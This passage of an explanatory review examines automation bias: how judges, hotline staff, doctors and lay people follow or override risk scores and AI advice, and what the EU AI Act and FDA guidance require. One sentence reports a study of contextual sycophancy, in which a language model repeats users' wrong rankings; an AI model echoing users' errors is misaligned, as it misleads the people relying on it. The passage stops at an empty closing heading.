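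An invented example shows how the method works. In 1,000 cases without the score, a judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 commit a new offence and 600 do not. In another 1,000 cases with the score, the judge releases 770, of whom 154 reoffend and 616 do not, so there are 4 more wrong releases.

The other kind of error is refusing release to people who would have stayed out of trouble. Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if the judge released everyone. The judge has wrongly refused release to *N* − 600 people when deciding without the score and *N* − 616 when deciding with it. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in both groups, so it cancels out. With the score, wrong refusals have fallen by 16 and total errors by 12.

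The calculation requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If judges told defendants about their scores, the defendants might behave differently.

In the real trial, the score changed decisions slightly but did not reduce errors. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could. When the PSA recommended cash bail, judges imposed it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. They still rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations they saw, and were probably right to do so on the whole. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA every time would have produced significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

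The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also compared groups of defendants. It found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judges' decisions, but it found some evidence that the PSA widened a gender difference by making judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

The small overall effect is typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

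### Which judges override well

An average over all overrides can combine very good ones with very bad ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) separated the overrides by judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that this research relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose that, out of every 100 defendants, one judge releases 70, of whom 14 reoffend, and a second judge releases 80, of whom 17 reoffend. If the second judge releases everyone the first would have released, three of the extra ten people reoffend. That gives an estimated risk of 30% for people whom the first judge would have jailed but the second would release. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses such differences between judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York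 City. The method is least certain for people whom nearly every judge would jail.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to salient events.

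All of them were professional judges, so being a judge was not enough to make someone good at spotting the algorithm's errors. The Wisconsin result looks more favourable to judges, but it compares all their decisions with a different tool in a single county.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments with invented tasks or past cases give researchers more control. In an online experiment, Green and Chen showed lay people the records of real defendants and asked them to predict reoffending, with or without a risk score. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one reoffended, but the results may not apply to defendants whom courts keep in jail. Participants who saw the scores predicted higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Other evidence is mixed. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts this result with an experiment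 by Dressel and Farid, in which the defendant's race did not affect people's predictions.

A score can also widen a racial gap even when people apply it the same way to every defendant. In a later experiment with 2,140 lay people, Green and Chen found that a risk score made participants give more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. If one group has higher estimated risk on average, giving risk more weight will lead to more detentions in that group.

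Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed experiments in the Netherlands to separate general automation bias from *selective adherence* as explanations for following bad advice. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's future performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

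In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

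Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret these results as showing no automation bias, but their test compares an algorithm with a person. It would miss people who trust both too much, such as the physicians whose accuracy fell by a similar amount whether wrong advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. The evidence for selective adherence avoids this problem because only the teacher's background changed.

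Selective adherence did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also behave differently from the public even without such a scandal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

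### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

The strongest field evidence that experienced users catch an AI's errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for staff who answer its child-abuse hotline. After each call, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family, meaning to investigate it. They can listen to the caller and look up hundreds of details in county records.

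The tool uses those records to predict whether the county will later remove each child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It shows a single score from 1 to 20, the highest of these predictions for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", but staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

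Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros where the records contained other values. Staff had therefore seen incorrect scores for some families, though these were usually only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 calls. They left out calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. The fault worked like the planted errors in the mammography experiment, but it was accidental and involved real families.

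Staff noticed much of what the faulty scores missed:

- When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, staff investigated almost 60% of the time. For other families with the same displayed scores, they investigated about 30% of the time.
- Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to face an investigation whatever score the staff saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.
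- When the tool did show the "mandatory" label, staff investigated 66% of the time. When the label was wrong, they did so 57% of the time, although declining required a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not see every outcome, so they compared decisions with the corrected score. That score is also a prediction, so a decision can agree with it and still be wrong. They therefore also checked how often investigators decided that a family needed services. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators decided this in more than half of the cases where the score was too low and in 15% of the rest. Staff had investigated a much larger share of the families whose scores were too low. If they had merely been overcautious about those families, the rate of needing services should have been lower.

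Staff do not seem to have ignored the tool altogether. After its launch, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate among families whose correct score was in the "mandatory" range rose from 58% to 71%. Yet the rate for these families was about the same whether the tool showed a high score or a low one, and the displayed score can hardly explain a rise among families whose displayed score was low. Perhaps the tool's arrival led staff to study the records more closely, or perhaps they would have investigated these families anyway. The evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they relied on them.

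Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

#### Why staff may have caught the errors

In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated aid often missed events for which it gave no alert. Hotline staff avoided many such errors, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff had information from the call that the tool did not use, and they could see the correct records even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool showed only a number, without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the records.

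The study therefore shows that experienced people can catch serious errors in real, high-stakes work, which short experiments cannot establish. It does not show that their experience was the cause, because it did not compare them with new staff. A newcomer who heard the same alarming call might also have ignored a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at noticing its mistakes.

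Access to separate information may matter as much as experience. A radiologist and an AI usually look at the same image, but a hotline worker hears things that are not in the tool's data. Judges in Maryland also knew their cases, yet they were less successful at handling comparable errors. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used calculation mistakes in sentencing recommendations to measure the recommendations' influence. Mistakes in either direction changed sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to accept mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences and to discount those that were too high.

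### Did hotline staff reduce racial disparity?

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the tool in a way that disadvantaged Black families. After its launch, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among families who should have had the "mandatory" label, the rate rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no apparent difference. But these comparisons did not separate correct scores from incorrect ones, so they don't show whether staff caught errors equally often for Black and white children.

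Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2022 that staff had used their discretion to reduce the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. County employees then told them that some of their data contained errors, including identification numbers that mixed up different children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data.

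| Children screened in for investigation | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool's high-risk rating followed automatically | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding still held. The racial gap was 10.8 points smaller with staff making the decisions than it would have been if the county had used the tool automatically. But the county never did that, and the gap hardly changed compared with staff's earlier decisions.

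A smaller gap also does not show that staff chose the right cases to override. If they had followed the tool for half of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, they would have investigated about 59% of Black children and 50% of white children, which would have cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 9.

It is unclear whether the overrides were accurate, because correcting the data reversed the result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and staff with the tool for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. A coin flip would be right about half the time on any yes-or-no outcome, so none of these figures is good evidence of skill.

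Part of the difficulty is again that decisions affect outcomes. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, which makes a prediction of removal look correct. Staff also disagreed with the outcomes the tool was designed to predict. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging staff by the tool's targets to judging players at a game they are not playing.

A field experiment in child protection offers a better comparison because it measured what staff did with and without access to a risk score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access reduced the racial disparity in investigations among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that, without a score, staff may have compared a Black child with a stereotype, while a low score led them to compare the child with other low-risk children. This would be the opposite of selective adherence, because the advice would have weakened the stereotype's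 influence, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly. They also caution that people with other beliefs or training might respond differently, since the staff they spoke to were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality.

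## AI familiarity, self-rated expertise and language: user differences other than job experience

People with the same job experience may differ in how much they know about AI, how they rate their own skill and what their first language is. Any of these differences could affect how readily they follow wrong AI advice. Some are also easier to change than experience, since an employer can teach staff about AI in a week.

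### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they feel they understand it but can't yet see its limits. Those who know a lot would fall in between. The prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

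To test this, the researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, with some of its identifying features hidden. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more. In about eight rounds out of nine, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

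The researchers scored each person's "AI background" from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, made up 40% of the score. Experience, such as programming or using AI applications, made up another 40%, and two quiz questions made up the remaining 20%. The table gives estimates of how often people switched their answer after an AI recommendation.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
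|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the rise in switching is stronger than the evidence for the fall. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve in which the log-odds of switching change by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², where *x* is the combined score. This curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but more than three quarters of participants scored below 0.32. The 16% matches the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The raw averages also fall at higher scores, but they peak much earlier, near the middle of the sample. The quiz result for top scorers is based on only the 25 participants who answered both questions correctly.

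### How two halves hide a curve

Researchers often split users into two groups, such as those with more and less AI experience, which can hide a curve like this. Suppose a third of users know little about AI and switch 20% of the time, a third know something and switch 25% of the time, and a third know a lot and switch 20% of the time. If a researcher splits users at the median, each half contains one of the outer thirds and half of the middle third. Both halves switch about 22% of the time, so AI knowledge seems to make no difference.

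If most people are on the rising side of the curve, splitting the sample in half gives a different wrong answer. On Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, someone with a score of 0.1 switches about 22% of the time and someone with 0.3 about 24%. Comparing the lower and upper halves of their sample would therefore suggest that switching simply rises with knowledge of AI. A yes-or-no question, such as the one about previous use of AI tools in the experiment with 140 radiologists, has the same weakness. Researchers can avoid the problem by using at least three groups or fitting a curve, but they need enough people at both ends.

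### Switching is not the same as overreliance

Horowitz and Kahn describe frequent switching as automation bias and infrequent switching as algorithm aversion, but their main measure counts a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong.

Someone who switched only when it helped would also switch often in this task. Participants got about 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. If they were wrong on 47% of the later aircraft and the advice was right half the time, such a person would switch in about 24% of rounds (0.47 × 0.5). The actual average was 23%. The people at the top of the curve could therefore be the most gullible participants or the best at using advice, and the switching rate alone doesn't show which.

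The study's appendix shows that among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests people who knew more about AI were better at telling when to follow it. However, the share also rises if people's first answers are worse, because more of the advice that contradicts them is then right.

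In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the same task to measure overreliance more directly. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators include trials in which the AI was right. Among only the trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

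The cadets knew more about AI, and West Point teaches them to work with it, so Kahn and colleagues suggest that education may have protected them. But the cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways. They had military training, took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52%. Many civilians were probably guessing, and giving up a guess to follow the AI is hardly over-reliance. The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, although the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

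Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include trials where people already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The 702 civilians should have had about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), and the analysis includes 1,592, so it can't have been limited to disagreements. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether cadets and civilians were equally prone to underreliance.

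### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 saw recommendations without errors.

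Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

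These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases in the error group had a planted error. If the doctors in both groups did equally well on the other cases, the adjusted loss on the three with errors was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in first-choice accuracy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

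Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, but without an untrained group, the study could not show this. No group worked without AI either, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, as in the mammography experiment. The main results do not separate junior from senior doctors, and with 22 doctors in each group, a comparison by seniority would have been very imprecise.

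Testing the effect of training requires assigning it at random, as Puppart and Aru did with high-school students in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). Students who read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not follow its wrong advice significantly less often, but they ignored its correct advice more often. The text seems to have made them more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors.

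Other lessons have had better results, though on different outcomes. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how users' mistakes affect the advice they get. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the model less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but users' errors still spread into its answers and lowered the users' final performance. Training may therefore improve the advice users get without making them better at judging it.

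In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. They gained most where they had been weakest, but they also did not reliably distinguish the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence. All of them attended the lecture, so this pilot can't show what the lecture contributed either.

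Information about the particular case may help more than general education. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other language models' ratings of its recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

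A benchmark score can only show a doctor how often to expect errors, whereas the traffic light can show which recommendation is wrong. The light may therefore have produced most of the gain, although the trial tested the two together. The doctors may also have deferred to the light instead of checking the advice themselves, which would work only as long as the other models did not make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

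### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Feeling expert at a task is different from knowing about AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes an experiment in which feeling expert changed how people responded to an AI that sometimes gave no advice.

The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debt. For each, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they picked two of the middle four decisions at random and showed "No advice available" for those. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it. They classed participants as experts if they rated their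 own financial skill highest, which was about a quarter of the total.

| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| All participants | About 64% | About 64% | About 0 |

The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming the same mix of people under both versions of the AI. A company that tested the feature on all its users together would conclude that it had no effect. The two groups responded significantly differently (p = 0.016), but the fall among people who did not see themselves as experts was not significant.

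Declining to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than made them more receptive. When their first choice was poor, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers think constant advice tires people who keep having to weigh it against their own opinion. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

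The AI's advice in this experiment was always good, because each decision had two equally good options and the AI only ever recommended one of them. The results are therefore not evidence about overreliance. If a system's advice were sometimes wrong, the same feature might make confident users follow more of its errors. Ideally, a real system would reduce that risk by staying silent when it was likely to be wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

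### Self-rated and tested expertise

The researchers also repeated the analysis using the accuracy of people's first choices instead of their self-ratings. They found no sign that the effect of declining to advise depended on accuracy, and concluded that it depends on how competent people believe they are rather than on their actual competence. That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong, because a handful of financial questions measures skill only roughly and the analysis could have missed a real link with accuracy.

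Confusing self-rated expertise with actual expertise can lead to bad decisions. Suppose 100 doctors call themselves experts, but only 50 of them are. When wrong advice contradicts a right answer, both groups keep their answer 90% of the time. When right advice contradicts a wrong answer, the real experts correct themselves 70% of the time and the others only 20%, for an average of 45%. A hospital that sees only the averages might conclude that expertise makes doctors stubborn and try to make all 100 trust the advice more, although the real experts already use it well.

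The aircraft experiment also doesn't separate confidence from skill. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because participants received feedback on each answer. Those who got every practice aircraft right later switched their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% among those who got none right. Confidence could explain this difference, but so could skill, because people who are good at identifying aircraft have fewer mistakes to correct and should switch less. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare people who have the same test score but rate themselves differently.

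### Making people think first

Some people also enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait that psychologists call *need for cognition*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designs that interrupt a quick decision, for example by making people answer before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation. But they mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

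An intervention like this can improve the average while widening the gap between users. People who dislike effortful thinking benefit least, though they may well need the most protection from overreliance. Because people disliked the most effective designs, a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may also remove that protection.

Later experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice, using skin-disease photographs and X-rays of dogs, had mixed results. They did not test whether people who enjoy thinking benefited more. In the skin-disease experiments, people who solved more reasoning puzzles deferred to the AI less. This is the closest evidence, but the puzzles measure whether people get past a tempting wrong answer, not whether they enjoy the effort. The result also does not show that an intervention would help people who solve more puzzles more than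 it helps others.

### Trust, age and education

People's survey answers about whether they trust AI are a poor guide to what they do with its advice. West Point cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on Kahn and colleagues' measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within the combined sample, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed its advice. The cadets were more likely than civilians to see benefits in AI and also more likely to call it dangerous, so a single trust score may hide mixed views.

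Horowitz and Kahn report that people who trusted AI more were more likely to switch to its answer. But their regression estimate for attitudes to AI is negative, which would mean that people with more favourable attitudes switched less, unless a high score on that variable indicates distrust.

Age had little effect on how often people in their experiment switched after AI advice. The estimated difference was less than 0.05 percentage points per year of age, or at most 2.5 points between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old. More educated people switched slightly more often, by 0.7 points for each step on a six-level scale, and women switched 3.5 points more often than men. These results combine right and wrong advice, so more educated people and women may have over-relied more or corrected more of their mistakes.

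Kahn and colleagues looked at wrong advice separately and found no detectable effect of age or sex. But their participants were all aged 18 to 26 and had all attended university, so the result provides almost no evidence about older people or people with less education.

### Language and disability

The best evidence on language concerns how people interpret an AI's expressions of confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied five languages. In all five, the models often sounded certain when they were wrong. They hedged most in Japanese and sounded most certain in German and Mandarin. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

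A warning such as "I think" may therefore protect English speakers better than its translation protects Japanese speakers, even if the model is equally accurate in both languages. A developer who tested such warnings only in English would miss this difference. The difference is in how people interpret particular words, and does not show that speakers of one language are more gullible in general.

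It also doesn't show what happens when people use a system in their second language. They might find it harder to notice that an explanation makes no sense, or they might check it more carefully because they read it more slowly. The aircraft experiment can't answer this either. It covered nine countries, and Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country, but they did not compare first-language and second-language users, and the task depended mainly on pictures.

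None of these experiments reports results for disabled users, so they don't show whether disability affects overreliance. Any effect could also depend more on the task than on the person. For example, a blind person who asks an AI to read a medicine label may have no practical way to check the answer. In that case, following a wrong reading would not be automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, but the person would still take the wrong dose.

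## What European and American rules require to be reported by group

Most of the evidence about which users over-rely on AI comes from research done voluntarily. A hospital that buys a tool depends on what the maker discloses, which is partly determined by law. The European Union and the United States both have rules on automation bias and on unequal performance between patients, but their main provisions don't require makers to report how different kinds of users perform when the AI is wrong.

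### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Most of the duties discussed here fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system. A hospital or agency that uses it is a *deployer*.

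The European Commission's published text of *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for particular "groups of persons on which the system is intended to be used". These are groups of the people the system is used on, such as patients or defendants, rather than groups of its users. The words "when appropriate" give the provider some room to decide that no breakdown is needed.

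In the accuracy formula's terms, the provider has to report *a*, the share of cases the AI gets right, and perhaps *a* for each subgroup, but not *c* or *w*, which describe what users do with right and wrong advice. Subgroup figures could still be very useful, because the invented hospital would learn from them that its AI was right for only 40% of one group of patients. But no one could have detected the unequal gains in the skin-tone experiment from such figures, because the AI itself was about equally accurate for both groups of patients.

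Another clause of Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider would arguably have to mention that trainees often followed the tool's errors if it knew this, but it would have much less to disclose if it had never tested trainees.

#### Awareness of automation bias

*Article 14*, also on the European Commission's site, covers human oversight. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article doesn't limit how often users may follow wrong advice or require providers to measure how often they do.

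Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan even after AI training. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, says many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are overly optimistic. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It is much harder for an inspector to establish that a doctor is "aware" of a bias than to check that a warning appears on the screen.

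*Article 9*, on risk management, comes closest to addressing differences between groups of users. When providers reduce risks, they must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training expected of users. They must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could choose to measure how accurate trainees are when the system's advice is wrong, but Article 9 doesn't require this.

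Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital gives its radiologists too little time to check the AI's marks, the provider may have no duty to act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias.

#### When the duties start, and how to test for them

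None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

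Under the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using a tool bought in 2027 without ever receiving the information that Article 13 requires.

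The detail may come from harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications. If a provider follows an approved standard, regulators presume that the system complies and have the burden of proving otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

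The German standards body DIN published a draft standard on human oversight in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to the page for its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table of contents lists a clause of less than a page called "Testing for automation bias". The heading alone doesn't indicate that providers will have to test trainees and specialists separately. If the final version required this, it would do more to expose a failing group than anything in the Act itself.

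There is also little official guidance on testing. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission also planned guidelines on the requirements for those systems, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

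### FDA guidance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. It has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Two FDA guidance documents are relevant to overreliance. Neither is binding, and the word "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, not required.

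FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that a device's labelling explain how well the device performs in important subgroups. It specifies these subgroups in more detail than Article 13, including patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, as well as the hospital and type of scanning equipment. It also recommends confidence intervals for every performance estimate, which would show when a subgroup is too small to judge. If a hospital can adjust the threshold at which the device raises an alert, the labelling should give subgroup results for each setting.

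The draft also says makers should tell FDA who the intended users are, what qualifications they need and what training they will receive. But the performance figures it recommends for the labelling include no breakdown by type of user. A maker could therefore follow these recommendations and label a tool as suitable for radiologists without mentioning that first-year residents do much worse than specialists when the tool errs.

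Usability testing could fill part of this gap. The draft has an appendix on the subject, and it asks makers to consider the risk that users will misunderstand information they need. A usability test can show that trainees misread a heatmap. However, a trainee can understand an incorrect BI-RADS score and still follow it, so the test would reveal overreliance only if some of the advice were wrong and the testers recorded whether users followed it.

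FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the AI guidance among those the agency hoped to finalise by the end of September 2026, along with separate guidance on the usability information that makers submit.

#### Software that escapes device regulation

The second document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final. FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier. The document interprets a 2016 law in which Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation.

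Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, so the mammography and aneurysm tools would remain devices. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), exempt software must also be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that FDA also points to automation bias, especially when time is short, and continues to regulate software for time-critical decisions.

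Automation bias therefore affects which software FDA regulates, but the exemption doesn't depend on measuring that bias. This is a weakness, because whether someone can review a recommendation independently depends on what they know. In the experiment with fictional breast-imaging reports, misleading estimates harmed early-stage residents far more than advanced ones, although both groups had the same information. The legal criterion concerns whether the software is intended to enable independent review, and exempt software needs no FDA marketing submission, so the agency wouldn't routinely check whether trainees can do that review.

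### What each rule asks for

The table gives the answers for the provisions discussed above. For FDA's draft, it covers the recommended labelling.

| Rule | Status | Results by patient subgroup | Results by user cohort | Results by whether the advice was right | Combinations of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, not yet applicable | No | No, but providers must consider users' experience | No | No |
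| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, not yet applicable | When appropriate | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | No | No | No | No |
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Draft, non-binding | Recommended | No | No | No |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Law, with final non-binding guidance | No | No | No | No |

In the invented hospital example, the tool's maker could satisfy the reporting provisions by stating that its AI was right on 90% of cases overall and 40% in the subgroup. The maker would not have to report that novices' accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the AI was wrong.

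### Should breakdowns by user be mandatory?

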